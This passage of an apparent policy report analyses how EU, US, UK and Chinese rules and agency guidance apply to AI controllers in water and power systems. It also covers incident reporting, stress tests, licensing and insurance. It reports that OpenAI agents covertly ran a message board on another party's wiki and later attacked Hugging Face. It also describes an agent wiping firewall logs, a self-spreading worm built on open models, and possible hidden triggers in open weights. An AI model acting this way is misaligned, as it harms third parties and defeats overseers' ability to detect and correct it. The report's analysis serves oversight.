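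| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Vendors and operators of AI safety components | Adopted, but not binding until 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large operators in the EU | Binding through national laws |
| Critical Entities Resilience directive | Operators that EU governments name as critical | Binding, with many first risk assessments due in 2027 |
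| NERC standards | Companies that run the North American bulk grid | Binding |
| CIRCIA | US infrastructure operators | No duty yet; final rule at the White House in November |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Binding since January 2026 |
| Guidance on AI in OT, December 2025 | Infrastructure operators | Advice |
| Guidance on agentic AI, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators | Advice |

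### Which AI does the EU treat as high-risk?

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be part of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

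Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the term through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

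This definition would probably cover an AI that monitors a tank for dangerous levels but not one that schedules pumps to save electricity, even though the scheduler's mistakes could empty the same tank. If the utility used a simple fixed-rule monitor instead of the AI monitor, as in the simplex design, the plant might contain no high-risk AI, because the Act does not count a system as AI if people wrote all its rules.

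The provider also chooses the intended purpose, so it has a reason to market its controller as an efficiency tool. Regulators can check that description against the provider's instructions and advertising. But a pump scheduler can be dangerous even if its provider honestly and consistently describes it as a way to cut bills.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the draft excludes systems that only inform, optimise or provide cybersecurity, but does not exempt a system as merely "preparatory" if it produces a specific recommendation. An advisory system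 can therefore still be high-risk if it meets the other conditions.

The narrow definition excludes many harmless forecasting tools, which was the EU's stated aim. But it fits the evidence on failures less well, because a language model caused a trip in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant through ordinary control, which the definition may not cover.

### What vendors and operators will have to do

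The AI Act places most duties on the provider, normally the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that these duties apply to providers based outside the EU. Those providers must also appoint a representative inside the EU if their system is high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers, use suitable training data, and test the system's accuracy and robustness. It must also write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logging. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it in a safe state. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the system before sale.

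The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions and assign trained staff with the authority to intervene. It must make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days at most, or within two days if the AI causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many serious disruptions. If a city lost its water supply overnight and then got it back, the provider might argue that it had nothing to report, unless the incident also caused serious harm to people, property or the environment.

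The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to critical infrastructure yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The EU's stated reason was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

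The delay could have lasting effects because the Act covers a system put on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A controller sold in 2026 might therefore stay outside the rules for its whole working life. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy. That deadline may cover systems for utilities that are part of a city government, but perhaps not those for companies that a city merely owns.

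The Omnibus moves AI built into machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). A utility that buys a pump with built-in AI may therefore have to look up different rules from one that buys the software separately.

### European resilience rules that already apply

Two older directives already affect utilities that use AI controllers, although neither singles out such systems. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff in energy, transport, water and other essential sectors. These organisations must manage risks to their computer systems, prepare for interruptions and consider the security of their direct suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures.

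After a significant incident, an organisation covered by NIS2 must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is any event that compromises data or the services that computer systems provide, whether or not it is an attack. It could include a software update that makes a controller shut down a treatment plant. The authorities may therefore learn of AI accidents through NIS2 before they do through the AI Act.

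The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical threats such as floods, accidents and sabotage. EU governments had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical operators. Once notified that it has been named, an operator has nine months to assess its risks, including its dependence on other sectors. Its other duties begin ten months after notification. These include taking measures to prevent and recover from disruption, and giving initial notice of a significant disruption within 24 hours.

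An operator named at the deadline will have its first risk assessment due in spring 2027. That would be a natural place to consider whether the waterworks can run if the data centre that hosts its AI loses power. The directive doesn't specifically require this, though, and an assessor who thinks of AI as office software might miss it.

### The United States is strict about the grid but not about water

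FERC-approved NERC standards bind the companies that run the bulk power system, and violations can cost more than $1 million a day. One standard requires grid companies to staff certain control-room positions with NERC-certified people. An AI cannot be certified, so the standard already prevents a company from leaving its main control room entirely to AI. It does not stop the certified operator from letting software make most of the decisions.

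NERC's security standards apply to AI as software. For the more important control systems, a company must authorise changes, assess supply-chain risks and keep a plan for responding to attacks. The most important systems also need testing before many changes. These rules would catch an unapproved model update, but they don't require companies to check whether the new model makes good decisions. NERC also found that most of the grid's technology falls outside the stricter tiers. State regulators oversee most local distribution, and the first federal standards for data centres are still to come.

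Water utilities face fewer federal requirements. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan every five years. Braham, the Minnesota town attacked in July, is well below that size. No general federal rule requires a water utility to test an AI controller before connecting it to the pumps, although state rules such as the Great Lakes policy on unattended plants may limit what the controller can do.

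The US still lacks a general duty to report cyberattacks on infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirement can't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

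Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the 2024 proposal would affect 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope. Utilities also complain about duplication, since one incident can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, as AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes.

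CIRCIA would probably reveal little about AI accidents. The law concerns interference with computer systems "without lawful authority", which fits an intrusion but not a mistake by a utility's own controller. The case for reporting would be much stronger if an attacker had deceived the AI with a hidden instruction. A utility might not know by the 72-hour deadline whether its AI had made a mistake or been deceived.

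California's SB 53 regulates the developer of a model rather than the utility that uses it. Developers above its compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It places no duties on a vendor that uses a smaller model to schedule pumps. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law comes closer to regulating the utility. It requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy, but leaves much of the policy's content to them.

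Proposals in Congress mostly concern attacks or the most advanced models. Associations of infrastructure operators want a ten-year renewal of the law that helps companies share information about cyber threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release, and it lists threats to critical infrastructure among the risks. Neither proposal would set rules for a small learned controller at a power plant.

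### What the agencies advise for operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is much more specific about control rooms than any of these laws. CISA also states plainly that following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how AI fails and keep their manual skills. They should also practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or the sound of a machine.
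2. **Consider whether AI belongs in the plant.** The operator should first ask whether an established tool would do the job, and then weigh the costs, the data risks and the vendor's role.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** The operator should decide who is responsible for what, and test the AI on equipment separate from the live plant before connecting it.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** The operator should list every AI component, monitor what goes in and out, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

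CISA illustrates the second principle with a hypothetical project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets before the project starts, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. This makes it harder for a vendor or manager to call a disappointing project a success. The operator also sets limits, such as using no more than 80% of the network's capacity for collecting data.

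CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It is firmer about safety decisions, which it says AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make. The EU's high-risk rules therefore apply mainly to a use that the agencies advise against, at least for language models. The rules mostly leave out optimising controllers, which operators are more likely to buy.

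CISA prefers "push-based" data transfer, in which the plant sends selected readings out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. One-way equipment can enforce this. An attacker who took over the AI's server could then read tank levels but would have no path to the pumps. This design works well for advice and maintenance forecasts. But a controller that sends commands needs some way in, so a utility that wants autonomous operation has to give up part of this protection or run the AI inside the plant's own network.

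CISA also lists what operators should demand from vendors. The contract should say which products contain AI, where the models run and how the vendor may use the plant's data. The vendor should warn customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. Operators should ask whether the product works without a continuous internet connection, and should be able to turn off its AI features. A large utility can insist on these terms, but a town of 1,700 people may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, which is a serious weakness in guidance that relies on bargaining.

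If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what took an action such as closing a valve. CISA leaves the thresholds to each operator, which is reasonable because a dam and a chlorine pump need different ones. However, two utilities can both follow the guidance and still have very different levels of protection.

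### Stricter advice for agents

On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US published guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It mainly concerns office computing and refers readers to the December guidance for control systems.

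The agencies sort the dangers into five groups. An agent may have more access than it needs, be badly configured by its designers, behave in unexpected ways, pass an error on to connected systems, or leave records too confusing to show who was responsible. In one of their examples, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, which destroys the evidence an investigator would need.

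The recommended protections resemble the permission systems described earlier. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should be unable to alter their own logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. High-impact actions require a person's consent beforehand. For moderate risks, the agencies suggest letting several agents approve an action together, though this may add little protection if the agents run on the same model.

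The guidance puts the ability to contain and undo mistakes ahead of efficiency, at least until testing methods and standards improve. It also suggests removing pointless tasks instead of automating them. None of this is binding, but the law firm Crowell expects it to influence how others judge an organisation. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises clients to keep records of how they reduced the risks. A utility that gave an agent unrestricted access to its pumps, for example, could find it hard to explain in court why it ignored the advice of five governments.

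### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on each industry's regulators. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance in 2025 on using AI within existing duties. Britain's cybersecurity regulations already cover large energy, water and transport operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends them to data centres and important suppliers, although many details depend on further regulations.

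The bill also covers companies that can control at least 300 MW of demand from smart appliances such as car chargers, whether or not they use AI. The battery fleet described earlier poses a similar problem, but it could draw only 50 MW. Six companies with such fleets could therefore reach 300 MW together while each remained far below the threshold.

China's rules give the state a more direct role. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" must test their security every year, and purchases that could affect national security may need a government review. Since November 2025, operators have had at most an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Power companies must also install one-way isolation equipment between their control networks and their office networks, a protection that CISA only recommends. An amendment to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026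 calls in general terms for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

An hour is long enough to send a warning but hardly long enough to diagnose the fault. The simulated acetone plant took about three hours to shut down after its pressure sensor failed, and the cause could easily have stayed unclear for longer. A short deadline lets a government quickly warn other plants that use the same supplier. Meeting it also takes up an engineer's time when the plant needs it most, so the first report should require very little information.

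### One controller, three companies

A hypothetical case shows how the European rules fit together. In 2028, a water utility in the EU buys a new AI controller from a Canadian vendor, which built it on a general-purpose language model that an American company hosts. The controller sets pump speeds and lowers the pressure when it predicts a burst pipe. Because the vendor sells it partly as protection against bursts, we assume that it counts as a high-risk safety component.

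As the provider, the vendor must test the whole controller, including the part that depends on the American model. It needs a written agreement that the American company will supply the information and technical access needed for this testing. The AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and to inform the businesses that build on them. If the model is above the EU's compute threshold, the American company must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission.

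Suppose the controller misreads a sensor and raises the pressure, which bursts a main and cuts off supply to 40,000 people. The operator on duty switches to the fallback. The utility must tell the vendor and the AI regulator, and send its NIS2 early warning within 24 hours. The vendor must investigate, and must report the event if it meets the definition of a serious incident. If the fault is in the product, the vendor must correct, disable or withdraw every unit it has sold.

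People harmed by the burst may also be able to claim compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured resident who proves that the controller was defective and caused the injury does not have to show that the vendor was careless.

The American company could also stop the controller by closing the vendor's account. But a sudden loss of access, like the one Anthropic's customers had in June, could cause an emergency as easily as end one. The AI Act does not guarantee the utility continued access to a foreign model. The utility's best protection is a fallback that works without the vendor, so the contract should address CISA's question about working offline.

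A US water utility in the same position would have far fewer specific duties to rely on. Its emergency plan should cover the loss of supply, and state drinking-water rules would probably require it to warn customers. Whether anyone tested the controller, kept its logs or told the utility about flaws would depend mostly on the contract.

### The same controller with a network's model

Suppose the vendor replaced the American company's model with one that strangers in an open network trained and published, such as Covenant-72B. The vendor would download the weights and run them on its own servers. Most of the duties would stay with the same parties, because the vendor would still sell the controller and the utility would still operate it.

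| Task | Vendor | Utility | Maker of the model, if a company | Maker of the model, if a leaderless network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Tests the finished controller | Assesses risks to its own service | Evaluates the model if it is above the threshold | Nobody has to |
| Record | Writes the documentation and builds in logs | Keeps the logs for six months | Documents the model, with exceptions for open models | Nobody has to |
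| Report | Reports serious incidents | Tells the vendor and the authorities | Reports serious incidents if the model is above the threshold | Nobody has to |
| Stop | Corrects or withdraws the controller | Switches to the fallback | Can withdraw a hosted model | Nobody can recall the copies |

The last column applies only if the network really has no leader. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under its own name, so a regulator could probably treat that company as the provider. Without such a company, nobody could sign the agreement on technical information with the vendor, and the Commission could not impose a fine.

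At this size, the change would make less legal difference than it would for a larger model. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computing that triggers the EU's strictest duties for models. Below that threshold, the AI Act excuses most open models from the documentation duties, even when a known company publishes them. The maker would still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but neither reveals much about how the model would run a pump. The gap would be far wider for a network that trained a model above the threshold, because nobody would have to check it for dangerous abilities before release.

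The vendor can make up for some of what it loses by keeping one version of the model, testing the controller thoroughly and putting fixed limits on the pump speeds. But it cannot find out everything the participants trained on, so it would struggle to rule out a hidden trigger. If another user discovers a flaw, nobody has to tell the vendor. A cautious vendor may conclude that it cannot honestly declare that the controller meets the rules, in which case the law will have worked reasonably well.

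The utility might also download the model and build the controller itself to save money. It would then be the provider as well as the operator, and would have to do all the vendor's testing and documentation. A national grid company might manage this, but a small waterworks with one technician probably could not.

If the model turned out to be dangerous, a regulator could order this utility to stop using it. Finding the other users would take longer. A high-risk system's technical file should identify any outside model the system relies on, but its entry in the national register doesn't have to, so the regulator would have to ask each vendor in turn. Controllers sold only to save energy might have no technical file.

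## How can governments prepare before a major failure?

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI in infrastructure before anyone knows what its worst failures will look like. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge studied lead in petrol, which took decades to remove because car makers had designed engines around it and refineries had invested in producing it.

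A waterworks could similarly become dependent on an AI that schedules its pumps. In the first year, staff can switch the AI off and return to the old timetable. Ten years later, the operators who knew that timetable have retired, and the utility may have built a smaller storage tank because the AI's schedule needed less stored water.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer options that would let them notice mistakes quickly and reverse them cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

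### Watching, planning and revising

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules, information and responses before a technology's harms are certain. The political scientist David Guston, who developed the idea mainly for nanotechnology, describes it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight (imagining several plausible futures instead of predicting one), public engagement, and cooperation between engineers and social scientists early enough to influence designs. The OECD's 2024 framework for emerging technologies turns this into advice for governments, with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation.

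For infrastructure, these ideas fit into a working cycle:

1. **Watch for signs.** A regulator collects figures that would probably change before a major failure, such as how much equipment AI controls without review. PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science, recommended a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to study the weaknesses of the country's infrastructure.
2. **Build scenarios.** Utilities, vendors and regulators work out what would happen if, say, a cloud company failed for three days. To judge the result, they need to know how much service is enough. PCAST also proposed minimum levels of service, which for a town might mean enough water for drinking, hospitals and firefighting.
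3. **Agree responses in advance.** Everyone knows which event starts a response, who carries it out and what legal power they will use.
4. **Revise.** The regulator changes the signs, scenarios and responses after each exercise or incident, and at fixed dates even if nothing has happened.

Governments often stop after the second step because a scenario doesn't commit anyone to anything. Agreeing on a response in advance is harder, but it means officials don't have to argue about whether to act while a vendor is lobbying them and the plant is already in trouble.

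Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that five sector reviews all found that AI adoption was moving faster than governance. In one sector, even a well-funded governance programme with review boards could not keep up with its organisation's use of AI.

### Is resilience cheaper to build in now?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that precautions will be cheap only for a short time. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to intervene or return to the old way of working. They therefore want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to apply established methods of managing technological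 risk before AI is deeply embedded. They argue that the money now going into AI can also pay for resilience.

The comparison with the internet is persuasive. Finding and removing the mobile modems that let attackers into US water systems in July 2026 takes much more work than never installing them would have. But the dilemma applies to precautions too, because a utility might pay for protection that turns out to be useless.

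A rough calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Suppose a hard-wired fallback costs $20,000 during construction and $100,000 afterwards. Ignoring interest, building it now costs less on average if the utility has more than a 20% chance of needing it later:

chance of needing it > cost now ÷ cost later

The true break-even point is lower because a utility that waits is unprotected until it finishes the work, but it is higher if new equipment might soon make the fallback obsolete. Manual valves, local gauges and offline copies of controller programs do well on this test because they are useful in almost any failure. An agent-ID system that works with only one company's protocol does much worse.

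RAND, a research organisation, makes a similar case for resilience as insurance. If AI causes few disruptions, resilience mainly protects profits, but if failures spread widely, it could determine whether some organisations survive. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also wants resilience to be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces another set of recommendations, due on 9 December, on AI-enabled cyberattacks against services that people's lives depend on.

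### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential system for reporting safety incidents in 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received well over a million reports.

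A shared register of near misses could help small utilities most. Suppose 300 waterworks use the same pump-scheduling model, and a flaw causes a near miss at each of them about once every ten years. A single utility would probably blame bad luck, but the register would receive about 30 reports a year. If one near miss in 100 became a serious accident, investigators could expect around 100 warnings for each accident.

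Autonomous controllers could also make reporting easier, because software can record every time the fallback takes over. But the number of reports would not reliably show how dangerous the AI was, because utilities with good staff may report more than careless ones. NASA gives a similar warning about its own data.

### Did OpenAI's late disclosure show that reporting must be compulsory?

The agent incidents of 2026 are a useful test because the public did not learn of the first one from the company responsible. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the visits to the German wiki from OpenAI's addresses took place on 21 and 22 June. If staff found the agents then, OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did. On 9 July, other OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report on that attack did not mention the wiki.

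Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents, under which any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior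 leadership. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company hoped its disclosures would help shape common standards and regulation.

Critics want AI companies to have a legal duty to disclose such events. Mowshowitz argues that companies should no longer be able to choose whether to do so. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company refused to answer.

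The new framework's main weakness is that OpenAI could have put the wiki case on the slower track, which has no fixed limit, because the wiki belonged to somebody else. If OpenAI had recognised the problem on 22 June, a six-day deadline would have expired on 30 June, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. One of the researchers who found the posts doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. That is hard to know, since OpenAI could have tightened its controls without telling anyone, but disclosure would at least have given outsiders a reason to press for tighter controls.

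The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. As The Next Web points out, the EU code that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' notes is not clearly either. The code also requires companies to report to the authorities, not to the public. A better reporting rule would apply whenever an AI acts on someone else's system without permission, even if the harm is small. The authority could delay publication while someone fixes a security flaw, but the company should not be able to decide on a delay alone.

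A reporting duty also works only if someone notices the problem. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. The earliest of the six incidents disclosed in September dates from October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin. Yet OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says all six were observed in the previous six months, so the company may have found some of them long after they happened. A public body that accepted reports from anyone could also have heard from the wiki's moderator in June.

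Others consider better security more urgent. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments that long-established security standards could have prevented. Chen partly agrees but adds that models also improved faster than OpenAI expected. Thallam still thinks Congress could set up incident reporting. The two remedies support each other because incident reports show which security controls companies keep getting wrong.

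Rules aimed only at large developers would miss decentralised AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 of a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that ran on publicly available models and adapted its strategy as it spread. An open model's developer might never hear of such an incident, so the duty to report would have to fall on the businesses that deploy or host the agents.

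Compulsory reporting could discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to disclose. Aviation deals with this by requiring airlines to report accidents while letting pilots report lesser mistakes in confidence, with some protection from punishment. Governments could set up the same arrangement for AI companies and utilities, and could penalise them for failing to keep the logs that would reveal an incident.

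### Stress tests and joint exercises

In 2009, US regulators asked how the country's 19 largest bank holding companies would cope with a deeper recession. They found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and published the results for each bank. Regulators could similarly ask every large battery company and power station what it would do if the same AI model failed everywhere on a cold evening, and add up the answers.

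A test can falsely reassure people if its scenario is too mild. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but that November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. People who do not work for the utilities or their vendors should therefore help choose the scenarios, as with the tests of AI and human operators proposed earlier.

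Joint exercises can show that several operators are relying on the same limited resource. Suppose five utilities each plan to hire 15 technicians from the same local contractor if their AI fails. Together they would need 75 technicians, but the contractor employs only 40. A regulator reading the plans one at a time would miss the shortage, while an exercise involving all five utilities would expose it. The electricity industry could use GridEx for this, an exercise on attacks against the North American grid that NERC has run every two years since 2011. An AI scenario could involve a hosted model that suddenly stops working, or one that keeps working but gives bad advice.

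### Licences for autonomy

A regulator could license AI systems according to what they may do without approval. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends directing precautions at the features or behaviour that create the risk, and using each sector's existing rules where possible, rather than imposing wholesale requirements. Licensing of this kind would target risky behaviour, because a controller that changes the chlorine dose would need a licence but a forecasting tool would not. The scheme could follow the division of tasks that Sharma and Pursiainen propose, requiring approval for high-consequence actions and allowing more freedom in routine operation.

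California has used a similar approach for driverless cars. Companies need one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer a public service. The permits give the state a way to take cars off the road quickly, as it did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The regulator said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging.

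They did less to prevent the queue of stalled Waymo cars during San Francisco's 2025 blackout, because that problem arose from the fleet as a whole. A licence for battery controllers should therefore cover the number of devices as well as the behaviour of each one.

Frequent updates are another difficulty, since a regulator could hardly re-examine every plant each time a developer releases a new model. The safety analysis of a simplex design stays valid when the AI changes, so the licence could cover the monitor and the fallback and let the utility replace the AI after a period in shadow mode.

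### Liability and insurance

Insurers can improve safety by inspecting what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done so since 1866, when boilers often exploded. An insurer could likewise charge a waterworks that uses AI less if its staff regularly ran the pumps by hand, or refuse to insure it if the AI had no fallback.

Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and in most years the total will be within about $32 million of that. If all the utilities use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. It would have to hold far more capital,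 charge much higher premiums or exclude such failures from the policy.

After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay claims of about $1.4 billion because its policies excluded acts of war. The two sides settled in 2024, more than six years after the attack, and a small utility could not wait that long for the money to replace its pumps.

Governments could partly follow the way the US insures nuclear reactors. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other reactors. The law that set up this system also limits how much the industry must pay, which critics regard as a subsidy. A shared fund for AI failures should at least charge utilities more when they depend on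 the same AI model.

### Limits on reliance on one supplier

International banking standards generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower or group of connected borrowers to 25% of its core capital. The borrower may be sound, but the limit means its failure should not destroy the bank. The cap on equipment per model suggested earlier would apply the same idea to a grid.

The EU's rules for financial firms take a softer approach to technology suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their suppliers and assess whether they rely too heavily on one. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical enough to supervise directly. Regulators can use this approach to see where concentration is, which they need to know before they can set a sensible limit, but it does not reduce the concentration. For AI, the register would have to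 name the underlying model as well as the vendor.

ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with more information sharing and security research. This could help protect the data centres that utilities come to depend on. It would not help a utility whose only supplier had withdrawn its model, so governments would still need a limit on reliance.

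### Agreements between countries

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before it did. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify one another quickly of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Governments can evidently agree on such a rule within months, but here they did so only after a disaster.

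An agreement on AI in infrastructure could start with equally modest duties. If a model caused a dangerous failure at one country's plants, that country would warn others whose utilities used the same model. Each government would keep a contact available at all hours. The agreement might also require governments to give foreign utilities a few weeks' notice before cutting off their access to a model, unless the model itself was dangerous. That notice would have helped any foreign operator that relied on Anthropic's models in June.

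An agreement to report accidents would be hard to enforce, because an embarrassed government could still hide one. Sharing fault data directly between grid operators would make concealment harder, much as Swedish radiation monitors made it harder for the Soviet Union to hide the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

### Three triggers for a grid regulator

Suppose a regulator oversees a region with 20,000 MW of controllable equipment, including power stations, batteries and large customers. The grid can absorb a sudden change of 1,000 MW. These numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to derive its own from studies of its grid.

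| Sign | Trigger | Response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity that AI controls without prior approval | 10%, or 2,000 MW | Joint stress test within six months | The region passes the test, and the regulator sets a new trigger |
| Largest share that depends on one model | 3%, or 600 MW | No new equipment may use that model, and owners plan how to spread the risk | The share falls below 2.5% |
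| Unannounced drills in which staff fail to take over in time | 3 out of 20 | Repeat all 20 drills; after a second bad result, plants that failed use AI only for advice | Each plant passes two drills in a row |

The second trigger is well below 1,000 MW because the response takes time. Suppose equipment using the most popular model grows by 200 MW a year. The figures reach the regulator half a year late, and halting the growth takes another year and a half. The calculation is the same as for the water tank:

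trigger = limit − growth × (reporting delay + response time)

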